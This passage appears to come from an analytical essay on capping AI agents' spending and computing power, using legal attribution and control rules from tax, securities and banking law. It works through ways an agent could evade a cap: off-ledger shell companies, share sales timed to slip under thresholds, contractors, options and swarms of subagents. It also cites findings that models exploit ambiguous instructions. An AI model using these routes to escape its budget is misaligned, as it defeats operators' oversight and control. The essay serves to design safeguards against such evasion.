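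The proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget, that searches stop at a fixed depth and that agents choose from a finite list of actions. The first assumption fails for language models because their answers vary in length. If usage varies at random, the theorem limits only the average total. Talluri and colleagues add a formula for an upper limit on the chance of a large overrun. With 50 steps of at most 6,000 tokens each, the formula puts the chance of exceeding the budget by 100,000 tokens below 1 in 60,000. For an overrun of 10,000 tokens, the upper limit is 89 percent, which gives almost no assurance.

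They tested the system on a small stand-in for the usual coding benchmarks, so the results are limited evidence of how well the agents write code. The proof doesn't depend on those results.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

The induction assumes that the ledger accurately records what each agent has spent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) shows how a lost message can break this assumption when agents run on separate machines, where messages can arrive late, twice or not at all.

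Suppose the purchasing agent divides its $10,000 equally between P and Q. Many systems return money to the pool if a payment gets no reply within a set time. The table compares that practice with Zhu and Wang's method.

| Event | Refund after a timeout | Zhu and Wang's method |
|---|---|---|
| Q pays a supplier $5,000 | $5,000 spent | $5,000 spent |
| P orders a $5,000 payment and the reply gets lost | Ledger waits | Ledger holds P's $5,000 as reserved |
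| The time limit passes | $5,000 returns to the pool | $5,000 stays reserved |
| Q asks for another $5,000 | Approved: $10,000 spent | Refused |
| P's payment turns out to have gone through | $15,000 spent | $10,000 spent |

Every allowance was within the rules when the agent handed it out. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the waiting agent can't tell a failed payment from one whose confirmation is late.

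Zhu and Wang use escrow, which means setting the money aside before the payment order goes out. It stays set aside until the payment gateway returns a signed receipt or signed proof that the payment did not happen and can't happen later. If neither ever arrives, the ledger writes the money off. At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = the original budget.

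This safeguard may leave some money unused. An agent that loses contact with the others can still spend what it already has in escrow, but it may have to wait for more.

Their method also covers a subagent that receives work from two agents. If P and Q each pass it a reference to the same $1,000, the subagent must not count this as $2,000. The ledger therefore accepts a merger of two allowances only if they came from different parts of the original budget.

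The proof rests on nine stated assumptions, including that nobody can forge a budget or a receipt, that records survive a crash, and that the gateway rejects duplicate orders and can enforce a maximum charge for each payment. The last assumption is that an agent can make a protected payment only through the gateway. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude hidden channels and passwords that an agent can use directly.

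They checked a simplified version of the method by having a program search its possible states, and ran two processes that they deliberately crashed at awkward moments. The budget held in all the tests. When they put the timeout refund back in, the tests detected it. They did not run the method with commercial language models or in a working business, and how often real payment services can supply the signed proofs the method needs is still unknown.

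### Money that never passes through the meter

Conservation limits only what agents do with the budget they receive. Suppose the purchasing agent spends $500 of its $10,000 on setting up an online shop in the name of a company whose owner has agreed to follow the agent's instructions. The shop earns $30,000, which goes into the company's bank account. The agent and its subagents have spent only $500 of the budget, so all the proofs above still hold, but the agent can now direct $30,000 that does not appear in the ledger. A gift to the company or the password to a customer's account would have the same effect.

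If the income goes into the agent's own account, the gate can limit how much of it the agent spends by counting every payment out, whatever the source of the money. A gate that checked only the balance would let the agent spend everything it earned. Neither kind of gate covers the company's account, because payments from it go through another bank.

The program can't find that account by applying the company-control rule to the share register either, because the agent owns no shares. The ownership graph needs a link that records the agent's power over the company. With that link, the program adds the company to the agent's set and the $30,000 to the agent's total. This puts the agent over its $10,000 limit, and the gate blocks its next payment. But the agent can keep spending the company's money until the operator or the bank puts a gate on the company's account too.

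## Which rules can be checked, tested on one AI system

The legal tests count different sets of holdings, so an AI agent can be within its budget under one test and far over it under another. The hypothetical example below applies the tests to the same agent.

An operator gives the agent a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours a week. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The agent has these holdings:

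- 400 GPU-hours a week in its own cloud account
- 150 in each of two subagents' accounts, on top of the 400
- a cryptocurrency wallet that it directs, which holds 60 percent of company P and 25 percent of company Q
- 100 that a contractor rents with the agent's money and on its instructions
- an option to rent another 250

P has 200 GPU-hours a week of its own, and Q has 300. P owns 30 percent of Q. Each share carries one vote, and the other shareholders have no connection to the agent.

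### Twelve totals for one agent

A limit on the agent's own account gives a total of 400. Adding the subagents' accounts brings it to 700.

The companies' hours are harder to count because the law has two main ways of doing it. A rule that multiplies stakes, like the EU's, counts 60 percent of P's hours, or 120, as the agent's. The agent's share of Q is its own 25 percent plus 60 percent of P's 30 percent, which makes 43 percent, or 129 hours. The total is 949, which is 51 under the limit. The company-control rule counts all the hours of any company the agent controls. The agent controls P through its 60 percent stake, and it controls Q because its own 25 percent and P's 30 percent add up to a 55 percent majority. All 500 of the companies' hours count, for a total of 1,200.

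A rule may also count the contractor's 100 hours, the option on 250, or both. The table shows every combination, with totals over the budget in bold.

| Treatment of P and Q | Neither contractor nor option | Contractor | Option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 700 | 800 | 950 | **1,050** |
| Proportional shares | 949 | **1,049** | **1,199** | **1,299** |
| Counted in full if controlled | **1,200** | **1,300** | **1,450** | **1,550** |

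The agent is within its budget in only four of the twelve cases. If the rule ignores the companies, the agent exceeds its budget only when the contractor and the option are both counted. If the rule counts a proportional share of the companies' hours, the contractor's 100 hours alone put the agent over. If the rule counts controlled companies in full, the agent is over even without the contractor or the option. A rule with section 318's 50 percent threshold would give 820 hours before the contractor and the option are counted, because the agent's 43 percent of Q is below the threshold and only its share of P's hours would count.

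Small changes in the facts can also reverse the result. Suppose the agent sells 5 percent of Q to a stranger. The agent and P now hold exactly half of Q, which is not a majority, so none of Q's 300 hours count under the control rule. The total falls from 1,200 to 900, or to 1,000 if the contractor's hours are included, which is exactly the budget's limit. Under the proportional rule, the same sale removes only 15 hours.

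A gap in the records can have the same effect as the sale. If the share register leaves out P's 30 percent of Q, the control rule counts P but not Q and again gives 900. If nobody has linked the wallet to the agent, the rule counts neither company and gives 700.

The right total depends on what the budget is for. If the operator wants to limit the cloud bill, it can count only the hours the agent uses. If it wants to limit how much computing power the agent could gather, the control rule fits better. Replacing P's managers may take a shareholders' meeting and several weeks, so the agent may not be able to use P's machines this week. A cautious operator would still count them now, for the same reason that an investor can have power under IFRS 10 before using it.

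### What a program needs in order to decide

The twelve totals depend on recorded numbers and on a few facts that somebody has to vouch for, such as who instructed the contractor, but not on why the agent acquired anything. Purpose matters only for the sale of Q's shares, which could be an ordinary investment decision or a way of getting under the limit. The legal devices fall into three classes along the same lines.

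| What a program needs | Legal devices | Part of the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Records alone | Daily totals for cash, the 50 Percent Rule, the EU's multiplication, section 318, the brother-sister test, the UK rule on cash-settled contracts, aggregate processing performance, budget conservation | The cloud accounts and the arithmetic for P and Q |
| Records and a signed statement | Power to vote or sell under Rule 13d-3, deposits "on behalf of" a customer, control under IFRS 10, the Federal Reserve's presumptions, the ultimate-parent test, affiliates under SB 53 | Who directs the wallet and who instructed the contractor |
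| A judgement of purpose | The structuring offence, Rule 13d-3(b), the end-result test for linked steps, economic substance, the British and European general anti-abuse rules, OFAC's guidance on sham transfers | Why the agent sold 5 percent of Q |

More rules can now be checked from records alone. Lawsky (2024) argues in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* that better language models and programming languages designed for tax law have made it realistic to write much of the substance and structure of tax law in formal symbols. Programs could then apply a statute and test it for consistency.

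Whether records are enough depends on who keeps them. If P's shares are tokens on a public ledger, a program can read the 60 percent figure directly. If P's founder keeps the share list in a spreadsheet, the program has to rely on the founder's word. An operator can therefore make a rule easier to check, without changing it, by choosing where the agent may hold assets.

Some tests in the middle row, such as whether business is on market terms, require an opinion as well as facts. An accountant can decide these questions in advance and sign the answers for the program to use, but the program's result can then be wrong if the accountant's opinion is wrong.

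Signed statements also change what it takes to get around a cap. If a cap covers only the agent's own account, a contractor who holds 100 hours of machine time for the agent breaks no rule by keeping quiet. If the operator requires every contractor to sign a statement that the machines are for their own use, the same contractor has to lie. Hiding the holding is then evasion rather than avoidance, and the contractor and the operator can be sued or prosecuted for false statements. The agent can't be, so its own signature adds little.

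### What records can show about purpose

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) examines how far a program can check rules about purpose, such as those that let hospital staff use medical records only for certain purposes, such as treatment. Someone who sees only what a doctor did can never be sure why, because the doctor could do the same thing for different reasons. Earlier automated checks relied on the assumption that someone had already labelled each action with its purpose, so in effect they depended on a person attesting to it.

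Tschantz and colleagues instead define purpose through planning. An action is for a purpose if it belongs to a best plan for achieving that purpose and the plan would do worse without it. The auditor models the possible actions, the chances of each outcome and how well each outcome serves the purpose, then works out the best plans. In their example, a doctor sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the doctor owns. If the X-ray already shows what is wrong, sending it adds nothing to the diagnosis, so the doctor did not send it for treatment.

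Suppose the agent's job is to process invoices, and the best plan takes 300 GPU-hours, which its own account covers. Hiring the contractor adds nothing to any best plan, so an auditor can conclude that the agent didn't do it for the job. But if the job takes 1,200 hours, hiring the contractor may be part of the best plan. The agent would then have got round its budget while doing its job, and an auditor using the test would find nothing wrong. The test can identify holdings that have no use in the job, but not avoidance that helps with the job, which is the kind an operator should expect from an agent that works hard at its task.

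The method also assumes that the auditor's model includes every option and that the agent always picks a best plan. A language model that hires an unnecessary contractor may just have planned badly.

Lawyers disagree about whether the idea of purpose fits AI agents. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so people might escape liability by using an AI program if liability depended on intention. They recommend objective standards, which judge conduct rather than intention. Gervais and Nay (2026) disagree in *The Phantom Agent*. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they point out that courts have never been able to look inside anyone's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

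Both arguments can be right, because they apply at different times. A court that infers intent from conduct can examine all of the conduct, including what happened after the disputed act. A verifier that has to approve or block a sale of shares can examine only the sale and what came before it. So Gervais and Nay's argument supports reviewing an agent's arrangements afterwards, and Ayres and Balkin's supports using objective tests beforehand.

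### Replacing the purpose test

An operator who can't judge purpose in advance has four main substitutes: broader objective tests, rebuttable presumptions, advance approval and later review.

A broader objective test counts more holdings, whatever the reason for them. The operator could respond to the sale of Q's shares by counting all of a company's hours toward the agent's limit if the agent controls the company, and a proportional share if it doesn't. After the sale, the agent still has 38 percent of Q (20 percent directly, plus 60 percent of P's 30 percent), which adds 114 hours. Its total is 700 + 200 + 114 = 1,014 hours, so selling 5 percent no longer gets it under the limit, and the operator doesn't need to determine why it sold.

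A broader test risks catching people it wasn't written for. *The new CFC tax landscape after OBBBA* (Ibrahim and Shen, 2026) describes an example from the yearly tax on American-controlled foreign companies, which Liberty Global also tried to avoid. Some groups escaped the tax by "de-control", cutting the American stake below the threshold while keeping a meaningful share of the earnings. In 2017 Congress responded by repealing a provision that had stopped the law from attributing a foreign owner's shares down to an American company.

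The repeal reached much further than de-control. If a foreign parent owned an American subsidiary and a foreign one, the law now treated the American subsidiary as owning its foreign sister, so the sister became an American-controlled company. An American investor with 10 percent of the parent could then owe tax on the sister's earnings, even if the group had never tried to avoid tax. The wider attribution also helped tax planners, and Liberty Global's Project Soy depended on it.

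Congress restored the old provision in 2025, for foreign companies' tax years beginning after December 2025, and added a narrower rule against de-control. The new rule uses the wide attribution to decide whom it covers, but not how much they owe. In one of Ibrahim and Shen's examples, an American subsidiary owns 9 percent of its foreign sister, and their parent owns the other 91. The rule attributes the parent's shares to the subsidiary to establish control, but taxes the subsidiary only on its own 9 percent.

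A budget could use the same split. The control rule's total of 1,200 hours would trigger a human review of the agent's new holdings, while the proportional total of 949 would be used to set how much it could still spend in the meantime. The agent could therefore buy up to 51 more hours of cloud time before the review was finished. This would suit a limit on costs, but it would be too loose for a limit meant to stop an agent gathering computing power, because the agent could already direct 1,200 hours.

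Rebuttable presumptions allow a broad test's mistakes to be corrected. Under a rule like the Federal Reserve's for investors who reduce their stakes, the agent would still be presumed to control Q after the sale until its operator showed that the buyer is independent and that the agent no longer decides what Q does.

People plan around presumptions as they do around any threshold. According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), formal hearings on control were rare under the Federal Reserve's earlier presumptions. Investors treated the presumptions as bright lines, arranged their deals to stay outside them, and consulted the Federal Reserve's staff. The tiers published in 2020 made the lines easier to identify, so the Federal Reserve's power to find control based on other facts still matters. An operator would need the same power to count a holding that no presumption covers.

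Advance approval best matches the timing of a payment gate. In banking law, anyone who wants to buy a large stake in a bank must notify the Federal Reserve, accept public comments and wait for permission. PolicyRisk's *Fed Probes Bank Share Control Changes* (2026) summarises notices of this kind. Agency law has a less formal version. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent sometimes has a duty to ask the principal for clarification before acting, and that the law sets out when an agent may pass its duties on to a subagent.

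The invented agent would need approval for very few of its actions. Its cloud purchases have a price and a known supplier, so a program can handle them alone. A person would have to review only the steps that create a new link in the ownership graph: the purchases of shares in P and Q, the contractor and the option. The program can calculate the new total for the reviewer. If the agent buys P first, the control rule's total rises from 700 to 900 hours, and buying Q then raises it to 1,200. If it buys Q first, that purchase adds nothing, and buying P then adds all 500 hours. Either way, a reviewer who saw only the second purchase, without the calculation, might not see why it mattered.

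The sale of Q's shares shows a gap in this method, because a payment gate checks money going out and a sale brings money in. The operator would have to require approval for transactions that lower the agent's total as well as those that raise it. The reviewer would also have less evidence than a court, because the buyer might hand the shares back a week after the approval.

The operator can use that evidence in a later review. If the agent buys the 5 percent back on the following Monday, the operator can treat the sale as if it never happened. Counting the contractor, last week's total becomes 1,300, which is 300 over the limit, so the operator can cut this week's budget to 700. Cutting a later budget works for a limit on cost, but it can't undo damage.

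Later review also produces a list of known schemes. The IRS keeps a public registry of "listed transactions", tax schemes it has identified as abusive. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) took 29 of its 36 test cases from this registry. Reviewers of an AI system's resource budget could keep a similar one. A program could then flag new arrangements that resemble an entry, but the registry would not help with a scheme that nobody had tried before.

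AI models could carry out some of the reviews, but an operator should test them first. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of the 36 tax schemes so that the scheme definitely failed, then asked four models whether it was arguably workable. A tax lawyer would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 14, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 20, and the older Llama 3.3 31. While preparing the test, the researchers found that models would make a scheme work by assuming facts they had not been given. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the counts are a poor guide to how a current reviewer would perform. The type of mistake still matters, because a reviewer that invents a harmless explanation for what the contractor did will approve it.

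### Where the analogy with law breaks down

The largest difference is timing. Courts and tax authorities can apply a standard years after the event, but a payment gate has to approve or refuse each purchase before the money moves. The gate can therefore use a standard only if a person applies it first.

A program can apply a finished rule to thousands of purchases with very little computation, so the case for rules is stronger for AI agents than for people. Kaplow (1992) points out in *Rules Versus Standards* that people follow a law more closely when they can easily work out what it requires. An agent can do this very easily, which helps if it is trying to comply. But an agent looking for the edge of a rule can just as easily find that selling exactly 5 percent of Q is enough.

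Overcounting also does more harm when a limit blocks purchases than when it only requires a filing. An agent with a counted total of 1,550 can't buy another hour of cloud time, even if it is using only 400, so its work stops.

The operator would probably raise the cap, perhaps to 1,600 hours, so that the agent can do its job. The agent could then sell its shares, drop the contractor and the option, and rent up to 1,600 hours directly. A rule that counts doubtful holdings in full can therefore allow more computing power than a narrower rule with a lower cap. A separate limit on the hours an agent can use at once, alongside the broad total, would prevent this.

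An agent may also look for gaps faster than anyone can close them. Kolt and colleagues describe a "pacing problem", in which law reacts to a technology only after the technology has changed. Legislators are slow even without AI. Congress, for example, took about eight years to undo the 2017 change to the attribution of foreign owners' shares. The model that Liu and colleagues trained kept finding variations after each patch.

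Unlike Congress, though, an operator can change a cap in an afternoon without a vote, and it can search its rules for gaps before the agent does, much as Fratrič and colleagues searched a formal model of tax law for loopholes. If the operator uses a model as capable as the agent and gives it more time, the operator should find many of the same gaps first. This works best for rules that can be checked from records alone, because the search can cover the whole rule. It works less well for gaps that depend on the agent's surroundings. An agent that has spent a month dealing with suppliers may know of a contractor who would sign anything, which no model of the rules would contain.

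This matters even when agents aren't adversaries. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested what models do when an instruction is ambiguous and conflicts with a goal they already have. In one example, a model with the goal of keeping as many gold rings as possible can interpret a request in a way that fits its wording and lets the model keep more rings. An agent with a 1,200-hour job and a 1,000-hour cap is in a similar position when its instructions don't say whether the contractor's hours count toward the cap.

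### For and against borrowing from law

The strongest reason to borrow from law is that people have already tried to get around its rules. Kolt and colleagues argue that courts test legal rules in real disputes, and that each decision adds detail. The documents that AI companies write to guide their models have far fewer worked cases behind them. Most of the holdings in the invented case correspond either to a dispute or to a rule that a legislature or agency had to revise. A designer starting from nothing might think of counting subagents and contractors, but few would think of a company that two minority stakes control only in combination, or an option that becomes usable the day after the count.

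Kolt and colleagues also stress legitimacy. Democratic legislatures make law in public, and citizens can challenge it and seek changes through procedures such as public comment and appeal. A company usually writes its AI system's limits in private. If regulators ever set budgets for AI systems, companies would have more reason to accept definitions of control that they already use in their accounts.

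The first objection to using these rules for AI is that they were written for humans. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that existing law may be ineffective or inappropriate for governing superhuman agents, and that current methods of getting AI agents to obey the law may not scale to faster and smarter systems. Attribution rules often rely on human limits. Section 318 relies on a person having few relatives, and the Federal Reserve's presumptions treat having two people in senior management as a meaningful tie. An AI agent, by contrast, can start a thousand subagents in a minute, and each can hold a different 4 percent.

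Legal rules can also work despite failures that might defeat a safety limit. A tax system works if most people pay most of what they owe, and a disclosure rule is useful if investors find out about most large stakes. If a budget exists to stop a capable system from gathering enough computing power to do serious harm, one missed holding could defeat that purpose, so a rule that catches nine evasions out of ten would be a poor safeguard.

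Teaching the agent to obey the law wouldn't solve the problem either. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, because capable agents could otherwise do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Such an agent wouldn't falsify its spending log or sign a false statement about a contractor. But it could still avoid its cap, because avoidance is lawful and an operator's cap isn't a law. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a minimum that other safeguards have to build on. Legal methods of interpretation might help more than legal rules. An agent trained to read its cap as a judge might, by asking what the operator meant to prevent, would count the contractor's hours without a written rule telling it to. It would also have to resist readings that suit its own task, which the language models with the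 gold rings failed to do.

The most practical objection is that an operator often doesn't need these rules. Legislators can't forbid people to own companies, hire workers or sign options, so they have to count what people do in these ways, whereas an operator can forbid an agent to do any of them. If the invented agent has no wallet, can't hire anyone and can't sign options, its total is 700 hours, all in cloud accounts. The operator can divide those hours among subagents as parts of one budget, and the conservation proof then covers every subagent, provided the agents can't get computing power from anywhere else.

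This removes the need for most attribution and barely hinders an agent that processes invoices. It would defeat the purpose of an agent that manages investments or runs a supply business, because that work requires owning shares or hiring people. For those agents, the operator has to decide how to count P and Q, and the legal tests are a better starting point than a cap on one account.
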